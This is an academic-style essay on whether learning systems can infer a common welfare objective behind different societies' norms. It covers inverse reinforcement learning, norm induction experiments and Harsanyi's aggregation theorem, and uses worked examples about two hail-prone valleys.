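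People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so it is possible to know something about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as sensible. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Most people would never think of writing this down. Other assumptions concern conflicts within a person, such as that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think that a full list would be too complex to write by hand.

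For the valleys, the assumption that people would rather eat than starve, other things equal, rules out the reversed explanation. Support for this assumption comes from what hunger does to bodies and what hungry people nearly everywhere say about it, rather than from the record of who shares with whom.

Assumptions about rationality are harder to borrow. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviours. A learner trained on American judgments might treat an Indian's deference to an uncle as a failure to pursue his own goals, while one trained on Indian judgments might treat the deference as one of his goals. Each learner could then find a single objective for both countries by classifying any behaviour that did not fit as a mistake.

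*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a way to replace some of these assumptions with data. Researchers watch people perform tasks with known rewards, learn how those people turn rewards into behaviour, and use this to infer rewards that are unknown. In the valleys, they might pay people for winning a simple market game, measure how far ahead they plan and how erratic they are, and then apply those measurements to the question of grain. This works only if the players understand the prize as the researchers do, and if people plan for their families the way they plan in the game. The first condition may have failed among the Lamalera, who may have treated experimenters' money like a share of a whale.

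### Nearly right models

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate worked this out for the three models that researchers use most: perfect optimality, the softmax rule described above, and Boltzmann rationality, a similar model in which people weigh each action as if they would act perfectly from then on.

They considered two standards for the inferred reward. The stricter one requires it to rank every possible way of behaving correctly. Under that standard, both noisy models tolerate a mistake about how noisy people are, but no other mistake. The looser one requires it only to identify the best way to behave. Boltzmann rationality tolerates more mistakes under this standard, giving the right answer as long as people take every action sometimes and take the best action most often. The model of perfect optimality tolerates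 no mistakes under either standard.

The condition that the best action is the most common one would often fail for norms. If most mothers keep fish from their infants because they wrongly believe fish is harmful, a learner using this model will conclude that infants do better without it.

For one society, getting the noise level wrong only stretches or shrinks the whole reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes. With several societies, the same mistake can distort the inferred objective. Suppose everyone in both valleys likes sharing and doesn't mind hunger, but people in the lower valley are twice as erratic (λ = 2). Then 71% share in the upper valley and 61% in the lower. A learner that assumes λ = 1 everywhere will infer d = 0.45 and D = 1, and attribute half the upper valley's sharing to a desire for food that nobody has.

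Mistakes about circumstances or patience are worse. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner has the transition probabilities or the discount factor even slightly wrong, none of the three models can guarantee an error in the reward below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem arises when a reward has large parts that nearly cancel. Suppose being fed has a reward of 1,000 and sharing has a reward of −449.1. In the upper valley, where p is 0.5, the log-odds are −449.1 + 450 = 0.9, and 71% share as before. If p were 0.499, the log-odds would be 0, and 50% would share. An error of one part in a thousand in the weather records could hide the difference.

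These are worst cases, and few people have wants so finely balanced. If the learner can assume that D is between 0 and 10, the same error in p changes the log-odds by at most 0.009, so a modest assumption about the size of people's wants removes much of the danger. The *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* paper reports a similarly encouraging result. If demonstrators pursue the same reward in every environment, and that reward is close to the true one, what the learner recovers transfers about as well as the demonstrators' own behaviour. Societies with different norm terms would violate the condition that the reward is the same in every environment.

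The people being observed may also be mistaken about their circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that people's beliefs about consequences are correct. If people in the lower valley think that the river dries up for misers, they may believe p is 0.5 when it is really 0. They will share 71% of the time because they want to eat, and a learner that uses the true p will conclude that they love sharing. The paper describes research on professional tennis players that inferred beliefs from a known reward. The researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, which let them infer what the server believed about different serves. A learner of welfare does not already know the reward, so in the valley it would have to ask people what they believe about the river.

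The circumstances may also depend on the norm. Sharing makes a household in the upper valley safer only because its neighbours share too. If nobody else did, p would be close to zero, and a household would gain almost nothing by giving grain away, even if it wanted food as much as anyone. Two valleys with the same hail and the same wants could therefore settle into opposite customs. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies situations in which one player responds to another, and reports that observing a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to identify the reward. Seeing what households do when their neighbours stop sharing would help explain why a valley shares.

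Societies may also still be learning what is good for them, as Mill thought. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is learning to act well. If an observer assumes only that the agent's regret over its past choices becomes negligible in the long run, the observer can infer only which action the agent prefers in each state. Under that assumption, an observer could infer from a record of slowly improving norms that people in the upper valley prefer sharing, but not how strongly they prefer it. A welfare objective needs the strength of preferences because it has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

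A learner can also take account of all the rewards that fit the data instead of picking one, as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes. Suppose the learner has studied both valleys, allowed for norms and false beliefs, and narrowed D to between 1 and 3. Every reward in that range implies that a hungry household gains from a sack of barley, so the learner can recommend delivering one. But whether a valley should give up a tenth of its harvest to pay for hail nets may depend on the true value of D and on how much people mind the storms.

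## Training and testing systems on data from groups with different norms

Researchers have built several systems that learn from groups that behave differently from one another. Most designers wanted a machine that could fit in with whichever group it joined, so they had it learn each group's values or rules separately. None tried to find one welfare objective behind all the groups, but their work shows which parts of that task a learner can already do and which parts its designers have to do for it.

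### Brothers, neighbours and strangers

The approach goes back to a model of how children learn morality from the people around them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote down how much a person values an outcome like this:

Uᵢ = (1 − cᵢ)Rᵢ + cᵢ Σ aᵢⱼRⱼ

Here Rᵢ is person i's own welfare, Rⱼ is the welfare of another person j, cᵢ is how much i cares about others rather than themselves, and aᵢⱼ is the weight i gives to j. The sum is over everyone except i. Nobody could learn a separate weight for every person they might meet, so the model builds the weights from six relationships: self, kin, one's own group, all people, people who have helped each other directly, and people who belong to the same cooperative community. The weight on someone is the sum of the weights of the relationships that apply, and cᵢ is 1 minus the weight on self.

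Suppose a farmer gives a weight of 0.4 to himself, 0.3 to kin, 0.2 to his group and 0.1 to all people. His brother gets 0.6 because he counts as kin, as a member of the group and as a person. An unrelated neighbour gets 0.3 and a stranger gets 0.1. The farmer will give up 2 units of his own welfare if his brother would gain more than about 2.2 units, a neighbour more than 4.4, or a stranger more than 13.3.

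The learner watches people make choices like these and infers their weights. It assumes that members of a group resemble one another, with each person's weights scattered around the group's average, and it estimates the average and the individual weights together. This is a *hierarchical Bayesian* model, and it lets a learner judge a new person from very little evidence. If farmers in a valley give neighbours an average weight of 0.3, and one choice by a new farmer suggests 0.7, the learner might settle on 0.4. (That is the right answer when the variance of the noise in a single choice is three times the variance among farmers.)

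Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner mostly saw choices by its own relative and its own group. It soon estimated their weights well but remained very uncertain about the other group's, even though it assumed that the other group's members also resembled one another.

The learner recovered a set of weights for each person and group. The simulation supplied the welfare numbers, so the learner didn't have to discover what welfare is or how much of it anyone gets. The researchers leave open what the numbers measure, which could be pleasure, achievement, liberty or even purity.

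The learner could also assume one average for all groups, or let the groups' averages vary around a universal one. That universal average need not explain the groups' norms, so it may not be the common source that the hypothesis needs. Suppose people give neighbours a weight of 0.4 where hail falls and 0.1 where it doesn't. The average is 0.25 if the data come from one valley of each kind, and 0.34 if they come from four valleys with hail and one without. To find out why the weights differ, the learner would have to connect them to the hail.

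*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim et al., 2018) applies the approach to real people's choices. It models answers to the Moral Machine's car-crash dilemmas and gives groups their own priors. A group's prior helps predict the choices of a new member, but predicting the choices of an unobserved group again requires a link between the group's average and its circumstances. The dilemmas are also narrow evidence about welfare, since they concern who should live rather than what makes a life go well.

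### Onions for a stranger

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to data from two cultural groups. The participants were 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help others more.

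Each participant played a cooking game in which two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. A soup takes three onions and earns its chef 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove and the other chef's were farther away. The participant could save the other chef a walk by leaving an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this left less time for their own soups. The other chef was a bot, which participants did not know, and it called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

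White participants shared 0.14 onions for every soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. People varied a good deal within each group, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones. The researchers suggest that future studies look at the influence of gender and politics.

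The researchers cut the first round's play into 2,958 short sequences. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. In 476 sequences, the onion went on the counter. From these sequences the learner inferred a separate reward function for each group, using features such as where the participant's chef stood and whether the other chef had an onion. Both functions gave a high reward for onions in the participant's own pot. The Latino group's function gave a higher reward than the White group's for an onion on the counter and for an onion in the other chef's hands.

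Next, the researchers tested both reward functions in six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, about the same number in one and more in the other two. In every kitchen, the function from Latino players assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the function from White players did.

Another task uses money instead of onions. One agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent starts with 2. Both have expenses of one or two units at every step, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The first agent earns about 1.25 units a step on average and spends 1.2, so it has little to spare. The poorer agent earns about 0.25. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or give away one unit.

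The researchers matched the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". Both agents gave a weight of 1 to having money themselves. The agent with White players' values gave a weight of 0.08 to the poorer agent having money, while the agent with Latino players' values gave it 0.27 and donated more often.

That result was to be expected, because by treating onions as money, the researchers had given one agent more than three times as much concern for its neighbour as the other. They did not test whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way with money, since no participants played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this. They cite a finding that Maasai men play a trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so a value learned in one setting may not carry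 over to another.

The method learned a separate objective for each group and was deliberately not designed to find a common source. The researchers want machines to learn the values of the community they work in, and they argue against looking for a universal code. The data could not have revealed a common source anyway, because both groups cooked in the same kitchen, for the same points, beside the same bot. In the standard model, one reward function can't produce two patterns of behaviour in identical circumstances, so the difference in behaviour had to be explained by a difference in what the groups wanted.

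That conclusion may be wrong, because the researchers recorded what participants did but not what they believed about the other chef. If Latino participants were more likely to expect the other chef to return the favour, they might have shared more even though they wanted the same things as White participants.

In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and a random half of them received onions from the bot. In the third round, they returned to the easy side. Those who had received help now shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others shared about as many as before. The reward functions were based only on the first round, so they treat participants' willingness to share as fixed, even though one minute of help was enough to change it. The stakes were also low, because everyone received a flat payment for taking part and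 giving away an onion reduced only their points.

### Agreeing on what safety is

Duncker asked whether people who judge an act differently have the same act in mind. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that learns what values mean separately from how much agents prioritize them. Agents compare two courses of action, choosing which one better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which one they prefer overall. The algorithm uses the choices about particular values to learn a scoring rule for each value, which it assumes the whole society shares. It uses the overall preferences to sort the agents into clusters and estimate how much weight each cluster gives to each value.

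For example, suppose a firefighter can either follow the manual or run into the building. Following the manual scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for saving lives at all costs, while running in scores 0.3 and 0.9. A cluster that weights the two values at 0.7 and 0.3 prefers following the manual, by 0.62 to 0.48. A cluster with the weights reversed prefers running in, by 0.72 to 0.38. The clusters agree on how professional and lifesaving each action is.

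The researchers tested the method on two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights. The researchers held back half of each agent's comparisons, and on these the learner's scores matched the agents' judgments about each value roughly 96% of the time. The cluster weights matched their overall preferences 97% of the time. The other society had 28 agents driving a car, with 14 sets of weights on reaching the destination, protecting pedestrians and avoiding bumps. There the learner correctly predicted overall preferences 91% of the time but found only four to six clusters. It was least accurate at judging comfort, at 75%.

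If real societies were like these groups, a learner could recover a common list of goods and each group's weights, but not a single objective. This would fit much of the evidence from the cross-cultural surveys. But a good can be on the list without being part of anyone's welfare, as is probably true of professionalism.

The researchers also supplied the common list themselves, and every simulated agent scored actions by the same rule. They justify this by saying that people within a society nearly agree about what values mean, with medicine as an example. That may be fair for one hospital, but it is doubtful across societies. Ragsdale found that even people taking the same survey meant different things by "equality". Since no simulated society disagreed about meanings, the tests can't show whether the learner would notice a disagreement or blend two meanings into a score that reflects nobody's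 view.

Asking agents for their preferences can reveal differences that watching them would miss. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report cases where the learner found two clusters that had different preferences but identical best behaviour.

### Rules apart from wants

A learner that gives each society its own norm term must distinguish what people want from what their neighbours require of them. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, model a want as a reward that an agent can collect in varying amounts, and a norm as a rule that the agent either keeps or breaks, with a penalty for breaking it.

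The simulated agents live in apple orchards beside a river. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a dirty river slows the growth for everyone. The possible rules include one against taking apples from someone else's territory, one that requires cleaners to clean the river when more than 30% of it is dirty, and one that requires farmers to pay cleaners in apples.

A newcomer infers the rules by looking for behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. If an agent that likes apples keeps avoiding a neighbour's full apple trees, the newcomer becomes more confident that a rule protects those trees. It assumes that everyone follows the same rules while pursuing their own wants, so it can combine evidence from everyone's behaviour.

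In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five rules, and the newcomer considered 68 possible ones. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of the real rules, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it inferred were real, which means it inferred roughly four real rules and nine false ones.

The newcomer inferred some imaginary rules from circumstances. The cleaners kept the river clean enough that nobody ever moved about when more than 55% of it was dirty, so the newcomer inferred a rule against doing so. It also doubted a real rule about wages. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer was only 40% confident that farmers had a duty to pay. It also inferred rules that overlapped with real ones, because it judged each rule separately and counted the same evidence in favour of several.

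Oldenburg and Tan also found that agents collected more total reward and fewer orchards dried up when the five rules were in force. The duty to clean accounted for much of the improvement, while the rules against picking apples where few remained seemed to have little effect.

They then replaced old agents with novices to see which rules would last. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations, including the valuable duty to clean, did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied only to agents in one role, so novices had few chances to see anyone carry it out. The obligations were also lost partly because of a quirk of the simulation, in which agents reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps and often abandoned a job halfway. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a norm's survival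 shows its value, because a norm may survive merely by being easy to notice.

In a further experiment, three agents started without any established rules. They watched one another, tried following rules they thought might exist, and gradually came to believe in the same ones, without punishing each other. Many of these rules were silly, which the researchers attribute partly to the internal penalty agents incurred for breaking any rule they believed in. A society can therefore agree on a norm because each member is guessing what the others follow.

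The system comes closer than the others to separating what agents want from the rules they follow, which a learner of welfare needs to do. However, it uses knowledge of what the other agents want to predict what they would do without the rules, and infers the rules from that, whereas a learner of welfare needs to infer the wants. Someone studying a real society usually has to work out the wants and the rules together.

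### Copying the wrong things

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can learn which behaviour a group enforces in *Reading the Room*. Two established agents and a newcomer answer difficult multiple-choice questions and can improve their answers by reading one another's reasoning. The established agents follow a rule the researchers invented, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". If the newcomer breaks the rule, they reply only "No response." instead of sharing their reasoning with it.

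The researchers used 48 such rules, all arbitrary, so that a model could not already know them from training. The rules therefore carry no information about welfare, and the experiment tests the earlier step of finding out what the norms are.

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it used a leading commercial model. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Newcomers did much better when the researchers added a component to work out the community's style or rule and edit their answers to fit. Performance still varied widely with the model and the kind of rule. As in the orchard, it helped to assume from the start that a norm existed.

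The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule was to include a certain symbol, and the habits were using another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer described the rule as requiring all four. In general, the newcomers that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. Components that compared accepted answers with rejected ones still copied habits, but somewhat less.

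Next, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying them would use up words the newcomer needed. Nearly all the newcomers became much worse both at following the rule and at answering the questions, and with the strongest model both measures fell by more than half. A newcomer that understood which behaviour mattered would have skipped the sonnet. The word limit may explain some of the decline, since it also leaves less room for reasoning. Children seem to do better. In research the paper cites, preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

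A learner with this weakness would mistake a habit such as tooth-brushing for a norm, then base its conclusions about welfare on a wrong list of norms. More examples may not help if they all come from people who keep both the norms and the habits. The learner would do better to drop one behaviour at a time and see whether the others still talk to it. This carries little risk in a debate about exam questions, but it could do harm in a village, where some of the norms protect people.

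### Testing a claim of recovery

Four checks would help to decide whether to believe a claim that a system had recovered the welfare objective behind the norms of many societies. Neither the cooking experiment nor any of the simulations above has passed any of these checks for real societies, though a few came close enough to show what passing would require.

One check is to leave a society out of training. The learner trains on all the others, then predicts the missing society's norms from a description of its circumstances and beliefs. Its prediction has to be more accurate than a simpler guess. Predicting the norms of the third valley, with its milder hail, would prove little, because averaging the norms of the other two would come close. The village with the upper valley's hail but less patient people is a harder test, because a guess based on weather alone would predict as much sharing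 there as in the upper valley.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues held back some comparisons for testing, but these came from agents the learner had already been trained on. Oliveira and colleagues had no third group on which to test the learner's predictions. Even if they had, the learner would have had no basis for predicting how that group differed, because the kitchen was the same for every group.

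The learner should also be able to predict how a norm will shift when circumstances change. If the upper valley gets its hail nets, the learner should predict beforehand how far sharing will fall and how soon. Otherwise, any failure could be explained away as habit. Oliveira and colleagues' six new kitchens don't test this ability, because only the trained agents cooked in them.

The third round would have been a better test, because real people had just received help and some had changed their behaviour. The learned reward functions would have failed it because none of their features records whether a player has received help. They therefore predict the same sharing in the third round as in the first, but people who had received help shared more.

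The objective may be right even when a prediction is wrong, because people's values may have changed along with their circumstances. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that someone who grows fond of one outsider may start to give more weight to all outsiders, to keep their principles consistent with their feelings. If the valleys began to intermarry in the same years the nets went up, sharing might rise even though everyone still wanted food as much as before. The learner would need some independent measure of whom people cared about.

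Another check is to compare the objective with what people say in private. If households in the upper valley share only to avoid hunger, they should say privately that they would happily stop once hunger was no longer a danger. A learner that took the apparent norm against women's employment in Saudi Arabia as a record of young husbands' wishes would fail this check. Private answers can also help distinguish between objectives that predict the same norms. If sharing actually serves the standing of the richest house, the families who depend on it may know. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because people who grew up with a norm may repeat it in private too.

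This check has not been run on any system here. Participants in the cooking study were not asked what they believed or how they intended to treat the other chef, and simulated agents have no private views beyond the ones their programmers gave them.

The remaining check is to compare a model in which a single objective explains every society with one that adds a separate norm term for each. The larger model can never do worse on the data used for fitting, because its norm terms can be set to zero, so the comparison has to use observations that neither model has seen. The norm terms also need some restriction, or any objective will fit. The hierarchical method can restrict them by treating them as scattered around zero, which makes large ones improbable. This assumes that the terms are unrelated to things like hail, and that assumption has to be justified.

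If the norm terms do not improve the predictions, that is evidence for a shared objective. If they do, a shared objective may still exist, and the terms give some idea of how much of each society's conduct that objective does not explain. Oldenburg and Tan keep norms separate from rewards, but they already knew that their experienced agents had norms. They did not ask whether a model without norms would have predicted the agents' behaviour equally well.

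Oliveira and colleagues could run this comparison on their existing data by fitting one reward function to all 300 participants, adding a term for each group, and measuring how much the terms help to predict participants left out of the fitting. But because everyone cooked in the same kitchen, the terms would also reflect other differences between the groups, such as their expectations about the other chef or the proportion of women. Telling these influences apart would take new participants who cooked in different kitchens and answered questions about why they shared.

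## Combining societies whose objectives differ

If the norm terms reflect real differences in what societies want, no single objective underlies their norms. Anyone who still wants one has to build it from the several objectives the learner has found.

### The middle of the road

Averaging the norms themselves fails even when both norms work well. British drivers keep left and French drivers keep right, so the average of their rules is to drive in the middle of the road. Letting each driver toss a coin is hardly better, because two drivers who meet will pick different sides half the time.

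Averaging the norms of different societies can produce a norm that suits none of them. Suppose a family in the upper valley needs ten sacks of grain to get through the winter after hail, and its neighbours give it ten. In the lower valley nobody runs short, so neighbours give nothing. Under the average norm of five sacks, the family in the upper valley goes hungry, while people in the lower valley give grain to neighbours who don't need it. Combining the objectives instead avoids this problem, since a single objective can be best met by giving ten sacks in the upper valley and none in the lower.

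### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to combine objectives. It relies on expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a number and ranks a gamble by the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of options by how good they are for that person fits expected utility theory.
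- The overall ranking fits it too.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last premise is a version of the Pareto principle that applies to gambles as well as to outcomes that are certain. These premises imply that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

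Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work for the valleys. Treat each valley as one person, with a utility of 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. On the overall scale, 0 means that both valleys have their worst outcome and 1 means that both have their best. Now take a plan that puts the upper valley at 0.6 and the lower valley at 0.5, and compare two coin tosses:

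- In the first toss, heads brings the plan and tails leaves both valleys at 0.
- In the second, heads puts the upper valley at 0.6 and leaves the lower at 0, while tails leaves the upper at 0 and puts the lower at 0.5.

In both tosses, the upper valley has an even chance of 0.6 or 0, and the lower valley has an even chance of 0.5 or 0. The two tosses are therefore equally good for each valley, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. A toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so the plan must be worth the sum of the second toss's two outcomes.

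While the lower valley stays at 0, only the upper valley's situation varies, so the overall ranking has to follow the upper valley's. If the overall scale gives *w* to the outcome where the upper valley has its best and the lower valley its worst, then putting the upper valley alone at 0.6 is worth 0.6*w*. By the same reasoning, putting the lower valley alone at 0.5 is worth 0.5*v*. The plan is worth 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*, which is a weighted sum. (The proof assumes that any outcome for one valley can occur alongside any outcome for the other.)

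The premises lead to adding people's utilities together without assuming it, because expected utility theory averages over chances. Critics of the sum therefore have to reject a premise. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second one in 1967. If two equally hungry families need the last sack of barley, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them. But the second premise implies that the toss is no better, because its two possible outcomes are equally good.

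### What the sum adds up

Harsanyi thought his theorem gave utilitarians the argument they lacked for adding up welfare. The economist Amartya Sen replied that the theorem adds up utilities, which may not measure welfare. Weymark (2005), who had helped to formalise this criticism, summarises it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He says that expected utility theory supplies only an ordering, while a utilitarian needs to know how large the gains in welfare are.

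Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Two people could have 5 units of welfare each, or one could have 10 and the other 0. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second. Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises can therefore be a prioritarian instead of a utilitarian.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem still links how good gambles are for a person to the right overall ranking. If playing double or quits with their own welfare at even odds is exactly as good for a person as declining, the right overall ranking is utilitarian. If declining is better for them, the ranking is prioritarian.

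Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi's utilities are one reasonable way to settle it, and once we adopt them, the sum of utilities is the sum of well-being. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen differently. They start with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by the classical sum, so they secure the link to utilitarianism by assuming part of it.

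If Greaves is right, the order of the policies is the same whether we call the ranking utilitarian or prioritarian. The distinction matters when a learner takes its welfare numbers from another source, such as a survey, because we can't assume that Harsanyi's theorem justifies adding those numbers.

### Nine hundred people and one hundred

Greaves accepts a second objection, that the theorem supports only a *weighted* sum. The premises require only that the weights *w* and *v* be positive, and the choice of weights can determine which option ranks highest.

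Suppose society A has 900 people and society B has 100. A policy would raise each person's welfare by 1 in A and lower it by 6 in B.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all the people | 900 × 1 − 100 × 6 | +300 |
| Add the two societies' averages | 1 − 6 | −5 |
| Add the averages after dividing B's scale by eight | 1 − 0.75 | +0.25 |

The first two methods differ in whether they give equal weight to people or to societies. Weighting societies equally protects a small society from a large one, but it makes each person in B count nine times as much as each person in A. It also makes the score depend on where borders are drawn. If A's people live in nine valleys of 100 and each valley counts as a society, the score becomes 9 − 6 = +3, although the policy's effect on each person is unchanged.

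The third method changes the units by dividing B's losses by eight, which means deciding that a loss of 6 on B's scale is as bad as a loss of 0.75 on A's. Counting people equally also requires a decision about how the scales compare. If B's losses were more than one and a half times their stated size, the total over all the people would be negative too.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This gives everyone the same utility function and removes the freedom to choose weights. But applying it requires knowing when a person in A and a person in B are equally well off.

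### Looking for a common unit

Behaviour cannot give us a common unit for comparing utilities across societies. In the softmax model, if people in B want everything eight times as much as people in A and are also eight times as erratic, the two societies will behave identically. Choices between gambles don't help either, since multiplying all of someone's utilities by eight leaves every choice the same.

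A common fix is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, cite a recent theorem that leads to this rule. Using it doesn't require comparing people's feelings. But if the scale covers only the options under discussion, a society choosing between two festival dates gets as much weight as one choosing between a harvest and a famine.

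Norms seem more promising because many already compare people. When the upper valley asks a household with a full barn to feed one with an empty barn, it treats a sack of grain as worth more to the hungry household. But that comparison covers only the valley's own members, and in many societies such comparisons would partly reflect rank. A treaty does compare two societies, but its terms may reflect only what each could make the other accept.

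Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several other ways to quantify well-being, each of which relies on an assumption. Researchers can ask how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match one person receiving a large one, but this assumes that benefits add up across people. They can count the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure, but this assumes hedonism and implies that a more sensitive person gains more from the same meal. Measuring hormones or neural firing assumes that a given level always means the same amount of well-being.

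Being well fed instead of starving is probably worth about as much to a person in society A as to a person in society B. If that difference is 10 points on A's welfare scale and 80 on B's, the learner has a reason to divide B's numbers by eight before combining the two. This reasoning works best for bodily harms. It's hard to find a benchmark for honour or peace with one's ancestors that both societies would accept.

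Refusing to compare people's welfare doesn't avoid the problem. Harsanyi argued that anyone whose choices satisfy his premises must act as if they made such comparisons, even if they lack the information to make them well.

### Whether seven means seven

When a survey asks everyone to rate their life from 0 to 10, people may use the same numbers differently, so their answers may not share a common unit. Some avoid the ends of the scale out of modesty, some compare themselves with richer neighbours, and those who believe that great happiness invites misfortune may be reluctant to claim it.

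Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2013), in *Are Americans Really Less Happy with Their Incomes?*, tried to correct for such differences between Americans and the Dutch. They asked people to rate how satisfied they were with their own income and how satisfied fictional people in short descriptions were with theirs. If two countries rate the same fictional person differently, they are probably using the scale differently. The Americans at first appeared much less satisfied than the Dutch, but after the correction the two countries were about the same. The method works only if people in both countries understand the descriptions alike and judge the fictional people by the standard they apply to themselves. Duncker and Asch would have questioned whether people in both countries understand the descriptions alike.

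Comparing average happiness is difficult even if everyone uses the scale the same way. Bond and Lang (2019) point out in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" have an order but no fixed distance between them, so stretching one end of the scale can often reverse which of two groups is happier on average.

The damage depends on the kind of error. If people in B always answer two points lower than people in A who feel the same, the error cancels when the learner compares answers before and after a policy. It would still mislead a prioritarian, who would think people in B were worse off than they are. If people in B instead spread their answers over a wider range, every change in B looks too large, and comparing answers before and after does not remove the error. Dividing by eight corrects for this second kind of error.

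### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Societies often don't, and this can set the Pareto principle against the sum.

Suppose societies A and B are considering a canal. If there is a drought, the canal will make A gain 2 and B lose 3. If the rains come, A will lose 3 and B will gain 2. People in A think the chance of drought is 0.9, so they expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = +1.5. People in B think it is 0.1, so they also expect +1.5. Both societies want the canal, yet their gains and losses add up to −1 whether or not the rains come.

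Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to act. Reasons to act come from what people believe and want, and here those reasons conflict. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to bring in foreign goods and techniques that will end a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin thinks their agreement is no reason for an international organisation to pay for the bridge.

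He also describes an impossibility theorem about an observer who follows expected utility theory and always endorses what everyone prefers. If people differ in both beliefs and utilities, then under some technical conditions the observer must adopt one person's beliefs or one person's utilities outright. Under the stronger version of the Pareto principle, no such observer can exist.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, address this problem by applying the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so both will fight only if each thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. They can't both be right, so the paper sees no reason for society to endorse the duel just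 because both men want it. Under the restricted principle, Gilboa and colleagues prove that society's utilities and probabilities are each a weighted sum of those of its members. In the canal example, equal weights give a combined probability of drought of 0.5. The canal is then expected to leave each society worse off by 0.5, so it is rejected.

The drawback of the repair is that it requires averaging beliefs. If people in A have a century of rainfall records and people in B have a rumour, an equal average gives the rumour as much influence as the records. Pivato and Tchouante note that averaging also fits badly with learning from evidence. Suppose a dry spring is twice as likely when a drought is coming. If A and B each update on a dry spring and then average, they put the chance of drought at about 56%. If they average first and then update, they put it at 67%.

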